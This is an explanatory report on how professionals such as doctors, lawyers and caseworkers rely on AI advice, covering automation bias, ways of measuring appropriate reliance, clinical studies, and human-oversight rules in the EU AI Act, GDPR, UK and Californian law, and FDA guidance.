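# Governing Everyday Reliance on AI Advice in Professional Decisions

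## What good reliance on AI advice is, and why it is hard to see

Reliance on AI advice means letting an AI system's output affect a decision that a person still makes and answers for. For example, a general practitioner (GP) may see a patient who has a chest infection and takes warfarin, a blood thinner whose effect some antibiotics dangerously strengthen. The GP can prescribe from memory or ask an AI tool, which gives an antibiotic and a dose within seconds. She may adopt that answer, ignore it, or let it partly change the prescription she had in mind. She can then spend two minutes checking the answer against a drug reference, or call in the next patient without checking.

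Her decision involves three choices: whether to consult the AI, how much weight to give its advice, and whether to check it. Lawyers, judges, caseworkers and other professionals make the same choices many times a day, usually without writing anything down. They rely on the advice if they adopt it, adjust towards it, or drop their own check because the advice is there. Legislators, courts and professional regulators now write rules meant to improve these choices. Employers also influence the choices, often more directly, through the software they buy, the training they give and the time they allow for each case.

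### How many professionals use AI

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and early February. Of those who answered the question on use, 72% had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. (The association's headline figure is 81% because it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.) Only 17% use AI for diagnosis. The most common application is summaries of medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the 2024 share. A summary of the standard of care is a form of advice, since a physician who reads one may well prescribe by it.

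The Nuffield Trust's *AI: how can general practice make the best use of it?* found that 28% of 2,108 British GPs used AI in their clinical practice in the summer of 2025. Its companion article, *How are GPs using AI?*, reports that 57% of the 597 users who listed their tasks used AI for notes and 28% used it to support clinical decisions. This means about 8% of all GPs used AI to support clinical decisions, a figure also given in Research Live's *Seventh of the public using AI for health advice*. Members of the public polled in March 2026 guessed that the share was 39%, on average.

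Lawyers have adopted AI at least as fast as American doctors. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports that the share of Texas attorneys using AI rose from 30% to 62% in two years. Legal research was the most common use, and 63% of users used ChatGPT, while 30% used the leading specialist legal product. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) reports a higher share, 83%, among more than 700 lawyers. Lawyers are also using AI more often. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 47% of law-firm attorneys said they use it three or more times a week, up from 27% a year earlier.

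People choose whether to answer surveys like these, and the questions differ slightly from one survey to the next, so the gap between 62% and 83% may mean little. The surveys may also undercount unapproved use, meaning use that the employer has not authorised or cannot see. They measure only roughly whether people choose to consult AI. If one lawyer asks an AI system for case law every morning and reads each case in full, and another pastes the answer into a brief, each counts as one user.

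### Two ways of going wrong

Good reliance, which researchers call appropriate reliance, means following AI advice when it is better than one's own judgement and departing from it when it is worse. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice or never seeking it. Under-reliance gets less attention, perhaps because the press doesn't report cases such as a doctor missing a drug interaction she would have caught had she asked an AI.

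Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of paying attention and checking for oneself. The usual definition comes from Mosier and colleagues, who studied automated aids long before current AI. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes their definition: the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when a pharmacist approves a prescription that the software failed to flag. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

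Automation bias and over-reliance overlap but are different. A judge who carefully studies a mistaken AI summary, finds it persuasive and follows it has over-relied on it without being inattentive. Someone who accepts all AI advice without scrutiny, meanwhile, will be right whenever the advice is right, which is most of the time with a good system. A rule that makes people pay attention addresses automation bias, but it does less for someone who pays attention and still judges badly.

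In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that how much judgement a person can be expected to show depends on the kind of error the AI makes. If its mistakes are random and leave no trace, nobody can pick them out, and the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. Case-by-case judgement helps only when the mistakes have a pattern that a person can learn or notice, as when a tool does badly with rare diseases or recent changes in the law.

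To measure how well people judge, Schemmer and colleagues have them decide, see the advice, and then decide again. Two ratios follow:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person held to their view.

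Both measures range from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an observer cannot tell whether someone who keeps their initial answer relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

They tried the measures on 199 online workers, who sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Each worker saw 16 reviews, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. Workers who received only the advice changed their answer in just 29.6% of the cases where changing it would have helped, and kept it in 71.9% of the cases where keeping it was right. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. The workers were lay people who did little better than chance, and the AI did no better than chance on these reviews, so the percentages do not carry over to any profession. They do show that under-reliance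 can be the larger failing even where everyone worries about over-reliance.

One ratio can also improve while the other worsens. In the experiment in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. Anyone who measured only one ratio would have judged the explanations a success or a failure, depending on which ratio they chose. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, counts this method among three main approaches and notes that there is little research on whether any of them holds across different kinds of work.

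Much professional advice is a number rather than a yes or no. Researchers often measure reliance on such advice by dividing how far a person moves towards it by how far it was from their first estimate. A solicitor who values a claim at £20,000, hears £30,000 from the AI and revises her estimate to £25,000 has given the advice a weight of one half. Whether that is the right weight depends on how accurate she and the AI each tend to be, which she and her employer may not know.

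### A thousand cases

Suppose a caseworker decides 1,000 benefit claims, yes or no, with advice from an AI system on each. The numbers are invented.

| Before the caseworker sees the advice | Claims | Claims she finally gets right |
|---|---|---|
| She and the AI are both right | 750 | 750 |
| Only the AI is right | 150 | 105 |
| Only she is right | 50 | 30 |
| Both are wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 885 |

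Her relative AI reliance is 105 out of 150, or 70%, and her relative self-reliance is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Alone, she would have got 800 claims right, so the advice has helped her a good deal. The AI alone would have got 900 right.

Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone, which this pair does not. The caseworker could meet that standard by still accepting 70% of the helpful corrections but resisting more than 90% of the wrong ones, or by still resisting 60% of the wrong ones but accepting more than 80% of the helpful ones. The second route looks easier because, when the two disagree, the AI is right three times as often as she is.

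An even easier way to reach 900 is to follow the AI every time. Her scores would then be 100% and 0%, and she would get 15 more claims right than she does now, but she would no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes. That would satisfy an office that only counts correct decisions, but it might not satisfy one that cares which decisions are wrong. If the 50 claims that only she gets right are mostly from disabled people whom the AI would refuse, losing those correct decisions could matter more than gaining the 45 corrections she now turns down.

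In 855 files, the caseworker's decision matches the AI's advice and both were correct. She had the right answer without the AI in 750 of them, and the AI changed her mind in the other 105. The file looks the same in both situations, and it would look the same if she had never read the claim. In another 70 files, her decision matches the advice and both were wrong. She would have made the mistake unaided in 50 of these, and the advice caused the mistake in the other 20.

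Counting overrides across files is of limited help, because people with the same override rate can get very different numbers of claims right. The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that the human decision-maker does not follow. Here it is 7.5%, since she departs from the advice in 75 of the thousand claims, rightly in 30 and wrongly in 45. A colleague with the same claims and the same override rate could get as many as 925 right by overriding all 50 of the AI's correctable mistakes and only 25 of its good recommendations, or as few as 825 by overriding 75 good recommendations.

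Telling these three people apart requires knowing what each thought before seeing the advice and what the right answer was. In ordinary work, both are rarely known. Most software shows the advice immediately, so the person either never forms a view of their own or forms one that isn't recorded. The right answer may emerge from an appeal two years later, or never. The choice to consult the AI is even harder to observe, because when a professional never asks, there is no advice to compare with anything.

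Asking people how much they rely on AI is a poor substitute for observing how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with their actual tendency to follow the advice, so the reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### When a check is worth making

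Checking everything would remove much of the point of using AI. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error, L the loss if the error goes through, and c the cost of the check. Leaving aside false alarms, a check pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose a solicitor has an AI summary of a lease. There is a 4% chance that it contains a serious error, and a check would catch 70% of such errors. An error that slipped through would cost £5,000, and the check takes £30 worth of time. On average the check prevents 0.04 × 0.7 × £5,000 = £140 of loss, so it is clearly worth doing for everyone concerned, taken together.

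The solicitor herself may have less reason to check. If her client, her firm and an insurer would bear nine tenths of the loss, the check is worth only £14 to her, so she has a reason to skip it if the £30 of time comes out of her own evening. With these figures, the check is worth its cost to everyone together once the error rate passes about 0.9%, but to her alone only once it passes about 8.6%. Between those rates, skipping the check serves her private interest but not the shared one. Many professionals check anyway, from conscience, habit or fear for their reputation, so the calculation describes an incentive and does not predict behaviour.

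Suppose the tool then improves, and the chance of error falls from 4% to 0.4%. The same check now prevents £14 of loss on average but still costs £30. It is no longer worth making, even for society as a whole, and a conscientious solicitor who keeps making it wastes an average of £16 each time. She should save her checks for cases where the loss would exceed roughly £10,700, or where something makes an error likelier than usual. Skipping a check that it would have been negligent to skip last year can therefore be sensible this year, and a fixed rule about checking can become outdated as the tool improves.

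The chance of catching an error can also change. It depends on how thoroughly people check, and *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, confirmed that how intensely people verify affects the quality of their decisions. The chance may also fall as tools improve. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a theoretical paper by the head of a compliance firm, assumes that people become less able to oversee a system precisely when the system is good. If so, the remaining errors are both rarer and harder for people to catch, and both changes make each check less useful.

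### What happened when people and AI worked together

The best-known study of whether a professional with AI advice decides better than either the professional or the AI alone is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, though it covers an earlier generation of systems. As Yang and Ma (2026) summarise it in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, the combination often did worse than the better partner alone on simple tasks such as recalling facts or sorting items into two classes. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks where one partner was much stronger than the other. The caseworker's 885 against the AI's 900 is a mild case of the same pattern.

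Yang and Ma describe later evidence on complex work as mixed. In some clinical settings, combinations of people and AI outperformed individual experts and standalone AI systems. In studies of evidence synthesis, the pooling of research findings, language models remained too unreliable to use without human oversight. More recent experiments also suggest that people still often follow wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of trials, and in 37.7% when the advice came with an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

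The most complete evidence of this among professionals comes from *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read 200 knee MRI scans for a rupture of the anterior cruciate ligament. Each clinician read every scan twice, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and with 14 days between the rounds. With the AI diagnosis, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the average time per scan fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4.

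In 833 of the 8,000 readings with AI, a correct AI diagnosis fixed a mistake the clinician had made unaided, and in 132 a wrong one misled a clinician who had been right. Those 132 made up 45.5% of the mistakes that remained with AI. People usually cite the study for this figure, and Bauer offers it as an example of human oversight failing. That is a fair reading of the 132, but their share is large partly because the AI had removed so many other mistakes. The error rate fell from 12.8% to 3.6%, and it would have been about 2% if the AI had misled no one.

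Wang and colleagues' table of outcomes also allows a rough calculation of the two ratios. When their own reading was wrong and the AI's advice was correct, clinicians took the advice about 97% of the time. When their own reading was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their reading about 76% of the time. These figures are rough because the unaided readings came from a separate session, and people sometimes change their minds between sessions for reasons unrelated to AI. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings. Clinicians using the AI were more accurate than either the clinicians or the AI alone, so they would pass Schemmer and colleagues' test, even though they lost about a quarter of the cases in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong.

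How much the AI helped depended on the reader's experience. It corrected an average of 36.1 readings per non-specialist and turned 4.5 correct ones wrong, compared with 4.4 and 1.6 per expert in sports medicine. The tool is right on 91% of scans, so a non-specialist who reads 79.0% correctly unaided has good reason to defer to it. An expert who reads 96.5% correctly has good reason not to, so a single instruction on how far to trust the tool would be wrong for one of them.

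Before the test, Wang and colleagues showed the clinicians examples of the AI's errors and warned them about diagnoses with low confidence scores. The AI still misled them most often in the 25% range of its stated confidence. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that it had misled them, and one explained that "the mistakes of the AI are obvious".

*Doctors share their thoughts on the use of AI*, in Clinical Services Journal, reports that doctors interviewed for the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, also felt confident in managing the risks of AI. In a Turing survey reported by Pulse, a magazine for GPs, only 1% of doctors said they would follow an AI system's judgement if they disagreed with it. They may well be telling the truth, but the question assumes that the doctor has noticed a disagreement, and automation bias prevents doctors from forming one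 in the first place.

Wang and colleagues also estimated the effect of having the software withhold its diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was more likely to mislead than to help. Misleading cases would fall by 41.7% and corrections by only 3.2%. They calculated this by replacing the aided readings with the unaided ones, and did not test it with clinicians. In a later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, withholding helped when the human outperformed the AI, but not when the AI was the better performer. Clinicians may become less likely to outperform AI on the task Wang and colleagues studied. *AI demonstrates comparable diagnostic performance to radiologists in MRI detection* includes 12 studies comparing AI with clinicians, and the AI often did better in them.

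The knee study took place in a laboratory, with one diagnosis to make and no patient present. Two of its authors worked for a medical AI company, and three held a patent on the model. The study is still unusual because it recorded what the same professionals decided with and without advice, on cases with a reliable answer.

### Who can act on the choices

Legislators can require human oversight, meaning that a person must be able to understand, question, override or stop an AI system. EU law divides the work between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Legislators can also impose a consultation mandate, which requires a professional to consult a given tool before making a given kind of decision. The difficulty is the same as with the caseworker's files. As Bauer points out, an authority can observe that an organisation assigned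 and trained someone to oversee the system, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, warns that a clinician can become a "procedural confirmer" of machine output. To avoid this, it says, a clinician needs knowledge, authority, time, information and independence.

Employers control most of the items on that list. They choose the tools, and they set the caseloads that determine how easily staff can spare time to check advice. Two minutes is easy to spare on a quiet day but hard to spare in a clinic running an hour late. Tool makers affect how likely the advice is to be wrong and, by showing sources or the system's confidence, how likely a person is to notice.

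Professional regulators can impose a verification duty, which requires individual professionals to check AI output before using it, and can discipline those who do not. A solicitor who could lose her licence has more at stake in an error than a tenth of £5,000. Courts also change what a professional has at stake when they order compensation or decide whether she met the standard of care, the level of skill and caution against which they judge negligence. But courts get involved only after the fact and see only what went wrong. Of the caseworker's thousand claims, they would see at most 115: 20 in which she followed the AI into a mistake, 45 in which she rejected correct advice, and 50 that she would have got wrong with or without it.

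## Laws that require human oversight of AI output

Legislators require human oversight so that whoever receives AI advice can reject it before a mistaken decision does harm. The most detailed law of this kind is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce similar but less specific requirements, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025).

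The AI Act places duties on an AI system's provider and deployer, but it does not specify how a judge or caseworker should treat a recommendation. It therefore affects individual decisions only through those two organisations. If the provider builds a tool that people can question, and the deployer picks someone able to question it, that person should then follow good advice and reject bad advice.

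### What providers and deployers must do

Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- "remain aware" that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias
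- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system.

The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build safeguards into the system or specify steps for the deployer to take. For instance, the provider of a benefits tool might display the evidence beside each recommendation and instruct the benefits office to let staff depart from a recommendation without a supervisor's signature.

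Article 14 also bars deployers from acting on a system's remote identification of someone from their face or other biometric data until two competent people have separately confirmed the match. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. For all other high-risk systems, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to question the output, but not that they do so in any given case.

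Article 26 covers the deployer. The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to decide about them. (A separate duty to support staff's AI literacy, in Article 4, concerns training.)

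Article 26 sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per decision, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An overseer with three minutes per file may well have the competence, training and authority that the Act requires. Anyone arguing that she needs ten minutes would have to rely on the Act's requirement that overseers also have the necessary "support".

### Which professional uses are high-risk

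These duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are in this class. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under certain EU rules. Much diagnostic software qualifies this way, as a medical device. The second is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including selecting job applicants, marking students, scoring people's credit, judging the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, examining asylum applications and assisting judges. For caseworkers, the European Commission's *Essential Services* page covers systems used to determine whether authorities should grant,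 refuse, reduce or reclaim benefits.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive, so a use that is missing from it is not high-risk by this route, however much harm it could do. A provider can also exempt a listed system if it performs a narrow procedural task, only prepares for an assessment, improves work a person has already completed, or looks for departures from past decision patterns and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Systems that profile people can never use these exemptions.

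The European Commission treats a tool as preparatory if it supplies general information, but not if it recommends an outcome in a specific case. The table applies this distinction to everyday work. Its court examples come from the Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page.

| What the professional uses AI for | Status |
|---|---|
| A judge receives a draft judgment with reasons | High-risk |
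| A judge receives precedents picked to fit the facts, with suggestions on how they apply | High-risk |
| A judge searches a public case-law database and reads AI summaries of the results | Exempt |
| A judge has a finished judgment proofread | Exempt |
| A court transcribes a hearing | Not a listed use |
| A caseworker receives a recommendation on a benefit claim | High-risk |
| A caseworker receives the legal provisions and internal guidance relevant to a decision | Probably exempt |
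| A solicitor looks for case law to advise a client | Not a listed use |

The solicitor falls outside the high-risk list because its entry on justice covers only judicial authorities and alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. In health care, a system that decides who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk, but the European Commission would not count one that only identifies people who need preventive care, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them.

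A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by having a person review the system's output before a decision is made. Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list, and it matters to the exemptions only as evidence of what task the system performs. This rule is stricter than Bauer's account of the draft guidelines, in which it covers only a person who cannot in fact overturn the output.

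These categories are weak because a tool's formal distance from the decision is a poor guide to how much people rely on it. A judge who trusts a wrong summary of a precedent may err as badly as one who trusts a wrong draft judgment, yet Article 14 covers only the draft. Summaries and legal research are also the most common uses of AI among American doctors and Texas lawyers. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the exemptions rest on the assumption that the tool has little influence on the outcome, which automation bias can make false. Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify, and no regulator reviews the claim beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier would require providers to consider the safeguards against automation bias before claiming an exemption.

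### General chatbots

A general chatbot can be used for almost anything, so whether it counts as high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider markets it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or advertising promoted them.

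Most everyday questions would still fall outside these requirements. Asking a general chatbot about an antibiotic, as a GP might, is not a use listed in Annex III, and a chatbot that its provider does not intend for medical use is not normally a medical device. A caseworker's use of a chatbot to polish a letter also falls outside the requirements.

Oversight is harder to require when a caseworker pastes a whole claim into a chatbot and asks whether to approve it, although the provider has clearly excluded such uses. Because of that exclusion, the chatbot as sold is not high-risk. If the benefits office itself turns it into a claims adviser, the office changes the system's intended purpose and so takes on the provider's duties. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility shifts in this way. But if the caseworker uses the chatbot on her own phone, the office may not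 know that there is anything to oversee. Unapproved use is likely to remain the hardest kind of reliance to regulate under Article 14, which depends on the provider and the office, because both can be absent.

The classification guidelines would not bind the courts even in final form. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

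### When the duties begin

Providers and deployers do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems with uses listed in Annex III, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for those systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said they postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were behind schedule. Until the standards are published, providers can use guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

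A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must comply with them only if its design later changes significantly. New copies of the same model are also exempt, so a bank could buy an unchanged credit-scoring tool in 2029 without its provider having to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. AI products change often, so many providers will probably lose the exemption sooner, but the exemption also gives them a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would make the tool easier to oversee.

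### Why a breach would be hard to prove

Once the duties apply, authorities can fine a provider or deployer that breaches them up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are lower for small firms. Laux and Ruschemeier ask how an authority could show that a provider had failed to make overseers aware of automation bias.

Courts can establish whether someone was aware of something, just as they establish a defendant's intent, but a provider can easily reply that it only had to enable awareness and did so with a warning in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reply because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. On their reading, a provider that never finds out whether its warning works has not met the duty, and evidence that automation bias occurred can count against it.

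Such evidence would be hard to collect. As with the caseworker's files, a single decision that matches wrong advice does not show whether the advice caused the mistake. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions, usually in experiments, and re-enacting an office's work for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could review what the office told its overseers about automation bias, or check from time stamps whether they approved files too fast to have read them.

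People may also disagree about the correct answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider of hiring software treats its output as unfair if women's selection rate is less than 80% of men's. With ten candidates of each sex, the software proposes interviews for three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the output fails the provider's test. But the difference is one candidate, and an overseer may reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law does not require her to apply the provider's threshold. The problem is worse in court proceedings, because the only way to test whether a judgment was right is to hold another legal procedure.

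Research links automation bias to screen design, tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people must answer for the result. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. Yet in the Act, automation bias appears only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should be read in the light of Article 14, so that deployers must deal with the causes they control. That reading is plausible, but no court has yet had the chance to adopt it.

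Laux and Ruschemeier's main proposal is that the harmonised standards, the technical documents that providers can follow to show that they comply, should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with that research. The most demanding version would require testing each oversight arrangement experimentally before use. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators or standards bodies would accept the cost, and they suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as a cheaper alternative.

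They also warn about overcorrection. Since the Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency to distrust algorithms, a provider might protect itself by urging overseers to doubt the output. The caseworker with a thousand claims accepted 105 of the AI's 150 helpful corrections and resisted 30 of its 50 harmful ones. If a warning made her stick to her own view in another tenth of each group, she would accept 90 helpful corrections and resist 35 harmful ones. Her automation bias would fall, but she would get 875 claims right instead of 885. The ten extra mistakes would affect claimants and the benefits office, and the provider could still say that it had taken the law seriously.

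### What a regulator can see

The ability to override is as hard to verify as awareness. As Bauer argues, a regulator can observe the procedure but not the ability, which it can verify no better than a client can. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that firms required to document their oversight often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough.

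Bauer looks to contracts for a substitute for inspection. A firm that sells AI-assisted expert work and says that competent people stand behind it could promise to pay the client a fixed sum, L, if the work fails. A firm whose experts really do catch errors would rarely have to pay, so it could afford a promise that a firm with idle overseers could not. The promise would therefore show clients whether the oversight works, which an inspection cannot.

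For this to work, the sum has to be large enough. If the work is worth v and the client can establish a failure with probability θ, she is fully compensated on average only if

L ≥ v / θ

If the work is worth €100,000 and the chance of establishing a failure is 60%, L must be at least about €167,000. The firm must also have the money to pay, and a court must be willing to enforce a sum 1.67 times the value of the work. The chance of establishing a failure falls if the client checks the work with an AI system built on the same model as the firm's, since the two systems may make the same mistakes.

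Courts often refuse to enforce agreed payments for breach of contract that are well above the actual loss, because they regard them as penalties. English courts have been more flexible since *Cavendish*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that allows such a payment if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer argues that courts would recognise an interest in keeping human experts capable only if clients visibly paid for that capability, but clients would pay for it only if courts enforced the promises that made it credible. In his model, a market where courts award only ordinary compensation can therefore stay that way indefinitely.

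Bauer calibrates the model's values instead of estimating them from data. He knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. The model is more useful for explaining why a market may fail to certify oversight than for forecasting. It also leaves out public bodies, where claimants cannot demand a contract before a caseworker decides their claims.

### How other laws define human involvement

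Under most data protection laws, unlike under the AI Act, involving a person can exempt a system from the rules. Organisations therefore have a reason to involve one, and legislators and courts have had to decide what kind of person qualifies.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for lenders to avoid the article by having an employee sign off each automated refusal. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

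Laux and Ruschemeier think this applies even when the lender's employee has real power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. The ruling addresses what people actually do more directly than Article 14 does, because its test is how far the outcome depended on the score. But a court still has to determine that, probably from a pattern of decisions. When the AI Omnibus took effect in July 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) noted that separate amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

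The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22, and its new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts. The Act also permits more automated decisions than before, except those based on sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Because organisations can now automate more decisions openly, they may be less tempted to appoint a token reviewer.

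California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing or health care, must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

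California's duty to review and analyse output goes further than Article 14, which requires only that people be able to do so. But a business that meets the definition is exempt from the rules, and its customers lose the notices and opt-out rights. This gives businesses a strong incentive to declare that their staff analyse each output, and an investigator who doubted this would face the same problems of proof as in Europe.

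### The American product route for clinical software

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and so needs no clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

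The agency's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how to meet the fourth condition. Developers should describe in plain language the data behind the software, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it has performed. They should also tell the clinician about missing or unusual patient data. A tool that reads knee scans would remain a device however well its developers explained it, because it analyses images.

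This gives developers a commercial reason to make advice checkable. In its 2022 version, the FDA also took automation bias into account, warning that people are more prone to it when software gives a single answer or when they have little time. It treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026 and now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

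The change means developers no longer have to pad a list with options no sensible doctor would choose, but more doctors will see only one answer. The condition still concerns what doctors can review, whether or not they review it. The mixed results of the experiment on explanation styles suggest that showing the basis of advice may not always help.

### What officials did when they could override

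Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) is the best-known critique of these laws. Green compared what 41 policies require of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, and that the policies can do harm by making a flawed algorithm look safe. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official then takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching.

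Two European cases, both involving older statistical tools, suggest that officials may rarely use their power to override the output. In 2014 Poland's job centres began to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Software calculated the profile from an interview, and the clerk could change it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that clerks did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. They had little time, feared having to justify a change to their supervisors, and tended to regard the software as objective. The government abolished the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

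In Catalonia, prison staff use RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend violently or break the terms of a release. Its scores inform decisions on leave and parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff had departed from the tool's assessment in 3.2% of cases.

A low override rate does not prove over-reliance, because a good tool needs little correction. Predictions of violence are surely wrong more than 3.2% of the time, but staff could be expected to correct only the errors they had some way to recognise. The Polish figure is more informative because of the reasons behind it. A clerk who fears her supervisor has a strong motive not to override the tool, even though she has the formal power to do so. Article 26's requirement of "authority" applies directly to her situation, provided that a regulator checks more than the job description.

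*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments, though this does not mean that they relied on it well.

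In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An overseer may therefore let through the discriminatory advice she is there to stop and override advice that favours the same group, and her override rate would still look normal.

The effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, many of them from ethnic minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can change decisions, as the drafters of Article 14 hoped. But a scandal that brought down a government is a much stronger reminder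 than a warning in a user manual, and the experiment did not test how long the scandal's effect would last.

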